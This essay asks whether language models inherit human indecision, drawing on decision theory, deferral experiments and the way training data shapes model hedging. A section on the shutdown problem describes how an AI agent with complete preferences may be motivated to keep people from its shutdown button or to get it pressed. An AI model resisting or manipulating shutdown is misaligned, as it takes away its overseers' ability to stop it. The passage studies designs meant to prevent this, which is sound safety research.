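# Do language models inherit human indecision? Deferral, hedging and clarifying questions as signs of incomparable options

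## Incomparability and the question of whether language models inherit it

Two options are incomparable for a person when neither is better for them and the two are not equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career is better for this person, but calling them equal also seems wrong. People facing such a choice may put it off, ask for more information, answer vaguely or refuse to choose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text that people wrote, including text in which people are undecided. It is an open question in decision theory and AI research whether the models inherit this indecisive behaviour, and whether they inherit any of what underlies it in people.

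Standard decision theory rules out Raz's chooser because it assumes completeness, which means that for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) states the assumption in this form and adds that theorists have long doubted it. An indifferent chooser values two options equally, so any small improvement to one settles the choice. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of two envelopes with three dollar bills in each. If someone adds a bill to one envelope, you want that one. A chooser who has no preference between two options but is not indifferent has a preferential gap.

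### The small-improvement test

We can tell a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly and seeing whether the chooser now has a preference. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year. The person prefers the better-paid law job to the original, since it is the same job with more money. If the person had been indifferent between the original law job and the musical career, they would now prefer the better-paid law job to the musical career too. But the person still can't decide, so they were not indifferent between the original options.

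To put the same reasoning in symbols, let A be the law career, A+ the law career with the raise, and B the musical career. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means indifference.

1. Neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ A.
2. A+ ≻ A.
3. It is not the case that A+ ≻ B.

If A ~ B were true, then A+ ≻ A would imply A+ ≻ B, which contradicts the third line. A large enough raise might still settle the comparison, but a gap requires only that some improvement or worsening not settle it.

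The argument is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the possibility in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that Savage also saw how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. The fact that people eventually choose is an old defence of completeness, but it proves little. The person with two careers on offer will answer the law firm by its deadline, perhaps after tossing a coin, and the answer does not show that the careers were equal.

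Thornley nevertheless defines preference in terms of choice. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. He grants that "preference" can also mean feeling happier about one prospect, or judging it better. The choice-based definition is useful for machines because an observer can apply it without first deciding whether a machine feels anything. However, inconsistent choices alone are consistent with either indifference or a preferential gap. To distinguish them, the observer still has to improve one option and check whether the agent now reliably chooses it.

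Philosophers disagree about what a failed raise shows. Some think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know it. Others think that "better career" is a vague phrase with borderline cases, like "bald", and that it is indeterminate which career is better. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, so Chang calls options "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, denies that incomparability in this narrower sense is what makes hard choices hard, and holds that a justified choice always depends on some comparative relation between the options. Careers on a par are still incomparable in the broader sense defined at the outset, which the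 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls incommensurability.

These readings differ on whether further thought or experience would settle the choice. If the lawyer-clarinettist just doesn't know which career is better, a year of trying both could end the hesitation. Derek Parfit, who defended a view close to Chang's, held that the imprecision in such comparisons is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". A person facing such imprecision could learn everything about both careers and still be undecided.

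### Behaviours that may come from a gap

Three behaviours often accompany indecision. Deferral is postponing a choice, passing it to someone else, or declining to make it when choosing was possible. Hedging is wording that weakens or withholds commitment to an answer, such as "it depends" or "there are good arguments for either". A clarifying question is a request for information before answering or acting. Psychologists have studied deferral experimentally, but outside a controlled setting an observer can't tell what caused any of these behaviours from the behaviour alone. The person who asks the law firm for another month may have a preferential gap, or may be waiting to hear about a scholarship. Someone may say "it depends" out of tact or fear of blame. A clarifying question, if anything, suggests ignorance, since people usually ask when they expect the answer to help.

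Machines can also defer when the options are completely ranked. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse a game in which a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it does not fully know. The robot can act at once, hand the decision to the human, or do nothing. They prove that when the human reasons imperfectly, the robot stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the human wants. In the basic version of the game, the human has a complete ranking of the options, and the robot defers because it does not know that ranking.

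### How a gap might pass from people to a model

The first stage of building a chatbot produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and cut it into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually follows slightly more probable, and this repeats over the whole collection. If a prompt then reads "I've been offered both jobs and I honestly", the base model continues it in ways that people tend to continue such sentences. Training at this stage does not reward useful or decisive answers.

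Helpfulness training comes afterwards and rewards responses that human or model judges consider helpful. In the common procedure, as Benavoli and colleagues describe it, the language model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict human approval. They then train the language model again to make high-scoring responses more likely. The person comparing the answers usually has to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable.

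Put together, the case for inherited indecision is a causal chain:

1. People have preferential gaps.
2. Their gaps lead them to defer, hedge and ask questions.
3. They do some of this in writing, and developers collect the writing.
4. A base model that learns to predict the writing reproduces the behaviour.
5. Helpfulness training then keeps the behaviour or removes it.

The argument that models inherit incomparability can fail at any step, and each failure would look different. If people mostly hedge out of politeness, a model could reproduce their hedging without inheriting anything about incomparable options. A model might also write "I can't decide between these" because the sentence is common in that context, while its choices between the two options are consistent and respond to every extra dollar. Conversely, helpfulness training could remove the hesitant phrases and leave a model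 that confidently picks law on one occasion and music on the next, even after the raise. Any test for incomparability in a model therefore has to examine its choices as well as its wording.

### Must a capable agent have complete preferences?

Theorists of artificial agents were interested in preferential gaps before anyone connected them with chatbot behavior. One reason was the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley shows how completeness makes this difficult, using an argument with the same structure as the small-improvement test.

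To be useful, an agent whose job is to make money must prefer a long run in which it earns $2 to an equally long run in which it earns $1. It might also face a short run, in which someone presses the shutdown button early. If the agent has complete preferences and no preference between the short run and the $1 run, it is indifferent between them, so it prefers the $2 run to the short one. That plausibly gives it an incentive to keep people away from the button. If it instead has no preference between the short run and the $2 run, it prefers the short run to the $1 run and has an incentive to get the button pressed. With complete preferences, the agent can therefore lack a preference in at most one of the two comparisons. With a preferential gap, it can lack a preference in both, because an extra dollar need not create a preference. Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have no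 preference between any two runs of different length.

Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem differently, by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They also want incomplete preferences, but for a different reason. They argue that an assistant learning from people has to allow for pairs of options that people cannot compare.

The proposal would be unlikely to succeed if intelligence itself required complete preferences. A family of "coherence arguments" supports the idea that it does. According to the usual version, an agent will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the related view that such arguments give a reason to expect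 advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently acts to make certain favoured outcomes more likely.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that no theorem supports the usual claim. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern prove that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. One of these is completeness, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent will meet it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y" and that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd. He shared the doubts about completeness but said that others had already raised them.

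The remaining problem is the money pump, a sequence of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose our chooser holds the law offer. They have no preference between law and music, so they might swap it for the musical career. If they are then offered the law job at a slightly lower salary in exchange for music, they again have no preference and might accept, ending with a worse version of the job they started with. Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, the chooser who has given up the original law offer refuses the lower-paid version and keeps the musical career. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and reason backwards through them, the policy never makes it act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports Thornley's answer,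 cites a formal version of the policy by Sami Petersen, and reports that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness.

Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, rejects the policy. He holds that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, so at the second trade the original law offer is gone and gives no reason to refuse the lower-paid job. Thornley replied in the comment thread that this concerns what rationality requires, whereas he was asking what advanced artificial agents will do, and an agent might well take account of offers it has turned down. That seems the right question for a prediction about machines, though it leaves open which kind of agent training will produce. Thornley also conceded that an agent following his policy would come to behave as if its preferences were complete once it had turned down a wide enough range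 of options, but he added that this might take a very long time or never happen.

Incomplete preferences raise another problem, separate from money pumps. Under the Independence condition of expected utility theory, if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble on X to an otherwise identical gamble on Y. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, over a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this condition and a second plausible principle for ranking gambles.

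Readers of Thornley's post disagreed about whether a highly capable system would keep gaps in its preferences. One found this hard to imagine, and expected an advanced system choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album to think about which was more valuable until it had a preference, since computation takes few resources. This objection works if gaps are a form of ignorance that thought can remove, but on Chang's or Parfit's view, more thinking need not help. Another commenter replied that every real agent has limited computation and uses some of it on each comparison. A third suggested that closing some gaps might take a hundred times as much thought, and that closing them arbitrarily could produce intransitive preferences, which a money pump can exploit.

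Sceptics also asked for an example of an intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Some commenters gave humans as an example, and one described a capable system that learns to mimic human values and acquires human preferential gaps in the process. Humans are good evidence that general intelligence and preferential gaps can coexist, but much weaker evidence about machines that learn from human text, because the mimicry scenario assumes that such a system would learn the gaps along with the values.

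## What people do when they cannot compare their options

The argument that language models inherit human indecision starts from the claims that people have preferential gaps and that these gaps lead them to defer, hedge and ask questions. Deferral is the easiest of these to study, because an experimenter can add "I'm not choosing now" to a list of goods and count how often people choose it.

The psychologists Shafir, Simonson and Tversky tell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopaedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir had already found the same pattern in experiments, in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). According to Gerasimou's summary of their findings in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed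 Through Rational Choice Deferral* (2016), many people will take either of two options when it is the only one available, but neither when both are available and each is better in some important respect.

People defer more often when two options conflict than when the second is worse than the first in every respect, so the conflict matters and not just the presence of a second option. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) illustrates this with options scored on two equally valuable attributes. An option with scores of 7 and 3 beats one with 6.5 and 2.5 on both attributes, but against one with 2.5 and 6.5, it wins on the first attribute and loses on the second. Both alternatives total 9, so neither pair is more valuable overall, but people are more likely to defer when they face the conflicting pair.

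This is hard to reconcile with a complete ranking. If Schelling could rank all his options and preferred the first encyclopaedia to going home without one, he should not have left with nothing just because there was a second one on the shelf. Alternatively, a second good offer may make people think it is worth searching further. According to Gerasimou, some of the later experiments on conflict ruled out this explanation.

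### Gerasimou's rule and two rival causes

Gerasimou, an economist, proposes a rule that produces the same pattern. The chooser picks an option only if it is at least as good as every other available option, and otherwise defers. In the earlier example, someone choosing between the law career and the musical career defers, because neither is at least as good as the other. Someone choosing between the law job with and without the $1,000 raise takes the job with the raise. Someone offered all three defers again, because the better-paid law job is better than the original but not at least as good as the musical career.

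Someone who follows this rule never chooses one option over another and then reverses the choice when given a different menu. Gerasimou notes that this consistency also guards against money pumps.

An observer can also use the rule to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference without improving either option. The observer offers many menus and lets the person select more than one item from each. If the person is indifferent between two options, they select both or neither whenever both are available. If the person can't compare them, they never select either one while the other is available.

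People also defer for reasons that have nothing to do with incomparability. Gerasimou models two of them:

- **Unattractive options.** The person has a complete ranking and a minimum standard. They take the best option if it is better than the standard, and otherwise wait.
- **Overload.** The person defers whenever the menu is too complex, and picks their favourite from any simpler menu.

Schelling's behaviour fits neither of these explanations well. He would have bought either encyclopaedia if it had been the only one, so both were good enough, and two is not many. If two items were enough to overload people, a clearly worse second item should make them defer as often as a conflicting one, but it makes them defer less.

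However, Tversky and Shafir also found that people defer less when both options are better. In Bhatia and Mullett's scores, people defer less often between (7, 3) and (3, 7) than between (6.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 6.5). The conflict is the same in both pairs, so Gerasimou's rule doesn't explain the difference, but a minimum standard for accepting an option does. Deferral rates therefore reflect several causes, which an experiment must be designed to separate.

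### Paying to put off a choice

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used real goods and made deferral cost money. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they showed people 26 menus, each with two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but were hard to compare. For example, the only wireless one came from a less familiar brand. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now" instead.

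At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each person, who then had to make a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they had chosen. Deferring cost these winners money, but less than choosing a headset and then switching. In the first experiment, each winner began with £7, lost £1 if they had deferred at that menu, and lost £4 if they switched from a headset they had picked. In the second, winners began with £8, deferring cost £0.50 and switching cost £6.

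About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred at nearly half of the menus. This suggests that people differ a lot in how willing they are to defer, even when they face the same options.

The researchers then checked whether the choices people did make were contradictory, meaning that someone chose headset X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another. Across the two experiments, 71% of the people who could defer never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference was statistically significant only when the data from both experiments were combined.

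Part of the gap in consistency arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus, and subtracted the share of these random choosers who happened to be consistent. The corrected figures were about 61% for people who could defer and 57% for people who had to choose, a much smaller gap.

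The clearest evidence that indecision played a part comes from a personality questionnaire about how hard people find it to decide. Among people who had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the least indecisive third. Among people who could defer, the figures were 78% and 72%, not a significant difference. Forcing a choice seems to have made indecisive people less consistent but had little effect on decisive people, as we would expect if deferral lets people skip the comparisons they cannot make.

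A third experiment, which used pairs of money lotteries instead of headsets, had less favourable results. Consistency did not differ significantly overall between people who could defer and people who could not, although those who actually deferred were more consistent than everyone else.

### How many people fit the rule

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also asked which model best explained each person's choices and deferrals together. They compared Gerasimou's rule with utility maximisation, in which a person has a complete ranking and always picks a favourite. For each model, they found the smallest number of decisions they would have to change for the person's record to fit perfectly.

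Of the 154 people who could defer, 71% made choices closer to utility maximisation and 29% made choices closer to Gerasimou's rule. Among the 54 who deferred at least once, 81% were closer to Gerasimou's rule, and 30% fitted it exactly. One such person chose headset V from a menu of V, W and Y, and headset Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, but deferred when V and Z appeared together, whether or not W and Y were also on the menu.

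The 81% figure is less decisive than it sounds because the version of utility maximisation the researchers tested never allows deferral, so every deferral counts against it. They did not run the same comparison against models in which people defer because the headsets are unattractive or the menu is too complex. They acknowledge that people with incomplete preferences could have produced the same records, but that this does not prove the deferring subjects had incomplete preferences.

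Overload does not look like the main cause, since people were about equally likely to defer whether a menu had two headsets or five. Other causes are harder to dismiss. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, where there was nothing to compare and deferring could only lose money, but 58 people still deferred on at least one of them. The main analysis excluded these people, leaving 86 in that group. The main results hold when they are included, but so many people deferring with nothing to compare shows that deferral alone is weak evidence of incomparability.

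### Distinguishing incomparability from indifference

A person who defers between two headsets might just be indifferent. Economists have tried several ways to rule this out. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, whose work Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, used a method close to the small-improvement test. Their subjects could keep both a lottery and a sum of cash available for a week, or commit at once to a slightly better version of one of them. An indifferent person has a reason to commit, because the better version beats both originals. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore classified a subject's preferences as incomplete if the subject turned down both improved versions to keep the original pair. But a subject might also turn them down because they expected to learn something useful during the week.

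Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people choose between two gambles or leave the choice to a randomising device. Half of the subjects randomised more than once, in a pattern that complete preferences could not explain. About half of these subjects would never pay a small amount to randomise, which is consistent with being unable to compare the gambles. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomising. People in the same experiment can therefore hand over a decision for different reasons.

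Gerasimou (2021) applied the multiple-selection test in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. He recruited 282 people and showed each 50 menus with two, three or four options. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants. Everyone could select as many options as they liked. Half of the subjects had to select at least one, and the other half could also defer.

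The payments gave people a reason to report indifference truthfully. Each person began with £2.40, and the experimenter drew one of their menus at random for the reward. If the person had selected everything on that menu, they received a random option and kept the £2.40. Someone with a favourite would avoid selecting everything, because they might get something worse. If they had selected only some of the options, they could choose among those at the end and keep the full £2.40, but choosing an option outside their selection cut the cash to £1.20. If they had deferred, they chose at the end, with no new information, and kept £2.10.

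Gerasimou analysed 273 people after excluding nine who always deferred or always selected everything. Of the 135 who could defer, 69 did so at least once. People deferred at about 12% of menus with two options, 7% of menus with three and 4% of menus with four. Choice overload would instead make deferral more common on larger menus. The payment rules could also explain the decline. Someone who hesitated between two options on a menu of three could select both and decide later for free, but selecting both from a menu of two meant accepting a random draw.

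Gerasimou then tested three models against each person's 50 decisions: utility maximisation, his own rule, and a model in which a person with incomplete preferences selects every option that nothing else beats. He counted a model as a good fit if it matched the person's decisions with no more than about five mistakes, counting partly correct selections as partial mistakes. None of 10,000 simulated people who chose or deferred at random came closer than about 20 mistakes to any model.

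| Best-fitting model | People who could defer (135) | People who had to choose (138) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 30 | 61 |
| Gerasimou's rule | 37 | 0 |
| Selecting every unbeaten option | 7 | 16 |
| None within five mistakes | 61 | 61 |

Thirty of the 37 people who best fitted Gerasimou's rule showed both indifference and incomparability. They consistently selected both options in some pairs and refused to select either in others. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people behave differently when they have a preferential gap than when they are indifferent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), the summary that accompanies the data, gives shares across both groups of 33% for utility maximisation and 22% for the two models of incomplete preferences.

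The classification of individuals is much less secure. Gerasimou split each person's record into the first and second 25 decisions. Of the 74 people who could defer and whose choices a model explained well, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from a model of incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, perhaps because they worked out what they wanted as they went along, while eight moved the other way. The experiment shows that people can behave as if they have preferential gaps, but most of the gaps it found may not be stable.

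The gift-card study also supports the earlier finding on consistency. Among people who could defer, 13% made perfectly consistent selections, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Making fewer choices cannot explain the gap, because simulated random choosers were almost never perfectly consistent, even when they chose only from the menus where the real subjects had made a selection. But Gerasimou tested the people who could defer in September 2019 and the others in January 2020 and September 2021, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who took part at each time.

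### Deferral as a time limit

Bhatia and Mullett explain deferral without assuming that preferences are incomplete. They start from a standard psychological model in which a person shifts attention between attributes, gradually accumulates support for each option, and chooses an option once its support reaches a threshold. They add a time limit, and the person defers if no option has reached the threshold when time runs out.

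On this account, someone choosing between an action film and a documentary thinks about excitement, which favours the action film, and then about information, which favours the documentary. Support builds slowly for both films, and the person runs out of time before either reaches the threshold for a choice. If one film were better in every respect, each thought would favour it, and it would reach the threshold sooner.

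Bhatia and Mullett show that one model with a time limit reproduces eight known findings about deferral. These include the effect of a dominated option, Ravi Dhar's finding that people defer more when options are closer in overall value, and the tendency to defer less when both options are good, which Gerasimou's rule does not explain. Replacing a good option with a bad one can make people more willing to choose by making the comparison easier. A simpler model of the same kind reproduces four of the eight findings. Bhatia and Mullett also ran an experiment in which the same people chose with and without the option to defer, and it confirmed their predictions about how deferral relates to decision time.

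If they are right, a person can defer when they value two options exactly equally, or when they slightly prefer one but that preference has not yet emerged. Deferral would then show that the comparison is difficult, but not that the person has no ranking. The small-improvement test could help distinguish an indifferent person who ran out of time from one with a preferential gap.

Response times in the gift-card study give mixed support to the time limit. If people defer because they run out of time, deferring should take a given person longer than choosing. Gerasimou found that people took about 13 seconds to defer and 9 to select a single option on menus of four. On menus of two, deferring and selecting a single option each took about 6 seconds, and selecting both options took 8. But these averages combine different people, and those who defer often may have shorter limits. People also frequently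 had to scroll down to defer, which would add time on the longer menus.

Incomparability and limited time may also explain the same hesitation at different levels. A person with incomplete preferences still goes through some mental process before giving up, and that process could be a slow accumulation of conflicting reasons. The two explanations conflict only if more time would have settled the choice.

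### When waiting and asking can help

Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who called incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from unresolved conflicts of value. Waiting for new facts can help only with the tentative kind.

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, tested whether people's liking for having a choice depends on whether they can compare the options and, if they can't, on when they become able to. They found that the same person could have different attitudes to different sets of options, depending on their preferences among the options. This fits the idea that people value keeping options open more if they expect to be able to compare them later.

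The headset experiments offer a rough check on whether people defer only when they expect information. Everyone in the first experiment could try on the headsets from their randomly drawn menu before making the final choice, but nobody in the second could. Taking away this information did not make deferral rarer. People who could defer did so at an average of 3.8 menus in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant.

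The change in price complicates the comparison. In the first experiment, deferring cost £1 and switching later cost £4, so deferring made financial sense only for people who saw more than a one in four chance of wanting to switch. In the second, deferring cost £0.50 and switching cost £6, so a chance of more than one in twelve was enough. Cheaper deferral could have made up for the lost information. Still, people in the second headset experiment and in the gift-card study paid to wait although they knew no new facts were coming. They may have hoped further thought would help, or wanted to avoid deciding. Gerasimou cites work by Mary Frances Luce suggesting that some people defer because they expect to regret a bad choice or blame themselves for it.

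Further thought may help some people choose more consistently. Among those who had to pick a headset every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, even without new information. But people who could defer did so no less often in later menus, so practice did not noticeably remove whatever made them hesitate.

Paying to wait is different from asking a question, and none of these experiments gave people a separate way to request information that could not settle the choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite personality research in which indecisive people were more likely both to delay and to seek more information. A person with tentative incompleteness would do this, but so might an anxious person who already has all the relevant facts. A question is therefore weaker evidence of incomparability than a deferral that brings no information, unless the observer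 knows that no answer could have changed the person's choice.

### Indecision in speech

In the headset and gift-card experiments, people could lose money by deferring. Saying "I'm not sure" carries no such risk, so it is a less reliable sign that people cannot compare their options. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer asked people to compare a lottery with a rising series of cash amounts. For each amount, people marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. Their payment depended only on their best estimate of the amount at which they would switch to the cash. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, people therefore had no financial reason to report the full range of their uncertainty accurately.

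People's reports of their own indecision partly match their behaviour. On a questionnaire scored from 0 (least indecisive) to 1 (most indecisive), people who deferred at least once in the headset experiments averaged 0.44, compared with 0.36 for those who never did. But the people who best fitted Gerasimou's rule did not score significantly higher than those who best fitted utility maximisation. The questionnaire was better at identifying people who defer than people whose deferrals form the pattern of a preferential gap.

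People can sincerely say they are undecided without making clear why. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) develop a formal model in which a person can have several priorities and be unable to resolve the conflicts between them.

Flanigan and Si distinguish this kind of conflict from indifference. If you must choose whether a runaway trolley kills your mother or a thousand strangers, you have strong reasons on both sides. If you must choose whether it hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, you have no real reason to pick either. You might say "I can't choose" in both cases. Back-and-forth reasoning would be better evidence of conflict, because an indifferent person has no competing reasons to weigh. Hedging is harder to interpret, since an indifferent person may hedge too. Signs of discomfort may come from the subject itself, because deciding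 which patient gets a donated kidney can be distressing even when you have no doubt about the answer.

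## What a model can learn about indecision from human text

A base model learns only from the words people wrote, without access to their preferences. Training adjusts it to match how often each continuation follows a given context.

Suppose that 100 passages in the training data open in much the same way, with someone describing two job offers. In 70 of them the writer goes on to "I can't decide", and in the other 30 the writer announces a decision. For each passage, the training procedure gives the model a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the continuation that actually followed. If the model assigns probability *q* to "I can't decide", its average penalty is

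−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

This penalty is smallest when *q* = 0.7. With natural logarithms, it is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 if the model assigns 50% and 1.39 if it assigns 99%. Whatever the frequency in the text, the model minimizes the penalty by matching it. If the model then samples from these probabilities over many runs on a similar opening, it will express indecision about seven times in ten.

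The 70% is the share of writers who expressed indecision, not a measure of how undecided any one of them was. Some of the 70 may have had a preferential gap, while others were being tactful about an employer or waiting for a third offer. If they all used the same words in the same context, training treats their text identically.

A writer's state of mind can still matter if it shows elsewhere in the text. Someone who has spent three paragraphs going back and forth is more likely to end undecided than someone who has just listed the drawbacks of law. A model that uses these signs will predict the text better, so training favours models that keep track of how torn a writer seems to be. But a model can keep track of a writer's indecision without being undecided itself, just as a biographer can predict that her subject will hesitate without hesitating herself.

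### What people leave unwritten

The written record underrepresents human indecision. Someone who leaves a bookshop without an encyclopaedia, as Schelling did, has nothing to review. Unlike the St Andrews researchers, an ordinary shop does not record every deferral. If 600 of 1,000 shoppers buy a headset and 400 go home undecided, the buyers write nearly all the reviews. A model trained on those reviews will learn about headsets mostly from people who managed to choose.

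Forums and advice columns have the opposite bias and overrepresent hard choices. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two careers, and 900 find the choice easy while 100 have a gap. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second post about it online, the forum receives 9 posts from people who found the choice easy and 30 from people with a gap. People with gaps then write 77% of the posts, though they are 10% of the choosers. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in how readily the two groups post would distort the record in the same way. A model could therefore write at length about agonising career choices and hardly ever about giving up on a headset, whatever the true rates of deferral.

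Advice columns print a reply after each dilemma, and the reply usually recommends something. A chatbot is in the columnist's position when a user brings it a dilemma, so text full of undecided people can still teach a model to answer decisively.

Written hedges are an imperfect guide to indecision too. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people hedge more when they speak to a boss, teacher or parent, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. Hedging also protects a speaker's credibility if they turn out to be wrong. The words are imprecise as well. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

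Ulmer and colleagues also counted expressions of uncertainty in news, books, scientific papers and Reddit comments, and found they varied considerably by type of text. The number 100 was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who were absolutely certain, while 50 was much more common in books and on Reddit than in scientific papers. How often a model hedges on a subject may therefore depend partly on where people write about it.

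### Two crowds with the same choices

Even a complete record of what everyone chose could mislead. Two crowds of 100 writers could each split 50/50 between A and B for different reasons. In the divided crowd, 50 writers firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. In the torn crowd, all 100 have a preferential gap and pick arbitrarily, and half happen to pick A.

If A is now improved slightly, to A+, both crowds split 50/50 again. In the divided crowd, the writers who liked A choose A+, but the improvement is too small to win over anyone who firmly prefers B. In the torn crowd, the improvement doesn't make any writer prefer A+ to B, so they still pick arbitrarily. A crowd of indifferent writers, by contrast, would all choose A+.

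| Share of writers who | Divided crowd | Torn crowd | Indifferent crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A+ over B | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Choose A+ over A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose A over B again, having chosen A before | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A model that matches the divided crowd's frequencies will pick A over B about half the time, A+ over B about half the time, and A+ over A every time. It therefore passes the small-improvement test for a preferential gap, although every writer it learned from had a firm preference. The model lacks a preference between A and B on Thornley's choice-based definition, but this gap comes from averaging over people who disagree and is not inherited from any one of them.

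Written indecision is one kind of evidence that could distinguish writers who are each torn between two options from writers who each have a preference but disagree with one another. Torn writers have reason to write "I went back and forth for weeks and then tossed a coin", while divided writers have reason to explain why their option is better. This evidence depends on writers reporting their indecision accurately, and a torn writer may later describe the choice as obvious.

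The other is whether a writer's earlier choice predicts the later one. In the divided crowd, someone who chose A last month will choose A again. In the torn crowd, assuming that each pick is independent, the earlier choice says nothing about the next. For a mixed crowd, let *g* be the share of writers who have a gap, and suppose the rest divide equally between A and B. Then

P(A again | A before) = (1 − *g*) + *g*/2 = 1 − *g*/2

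If 80% of the people who chose A choose it again, *g* is 40%.

The calculation is harder for real people, because someone who picked law arbitrarily may stick with it out of habit or come to like it. They would then look like someone who had preferred law from the start. Someone with a firm preference may also change their mind. Repeated choices are therefore better evidence when they vary over a short period than when they stay the same.

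A model can learn the difference between the divided crowd and the torn crowd only if its training data contains evidence of it. If every document records a single choice and no reasons, the two crowds produce the same text, so no model can learn to tell them apart. If documents often show the same person choosing twice, a model trained on the divided crowd's text learns to be consistent with choices already in the context. It would still split 50/50 between A and B when the prompt showed no earlier choice. But if the prompt showed the writer choosing A earlier, it would choose A again, whereas a model trained on the torn crowd's text could still choose either.

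### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents face the same problem in practice. They prompt the model to answer as a person they describe, and repeat this for many people. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Argyle and colleagues found that prompts with demographic details could reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys, but Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers could misrepresent how opinion varies within and between groups.

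Matching a crowd's aggregate answers would not show whether its members disagree with each other or are each torn. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that one line of research compares the distributions of simulated and human answers to each question, without comparing individuals. Other work matches each simulated answer to a real respondent's, but still scores one question at a time. Park and colleagues, who built simulated respondents from interviews with Americans, acknowledge that a simulation can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together across the sample. To tell the two kinds of crowd apart, we need to know how one person's answers relate to each other.

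Simulations can also understate how much people disagree. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on every question, and their standard deviation was on average about 24% of the human one. For attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, the figure was up to 70%, perhaps because the models had learned that Singaporeans disagree about it.

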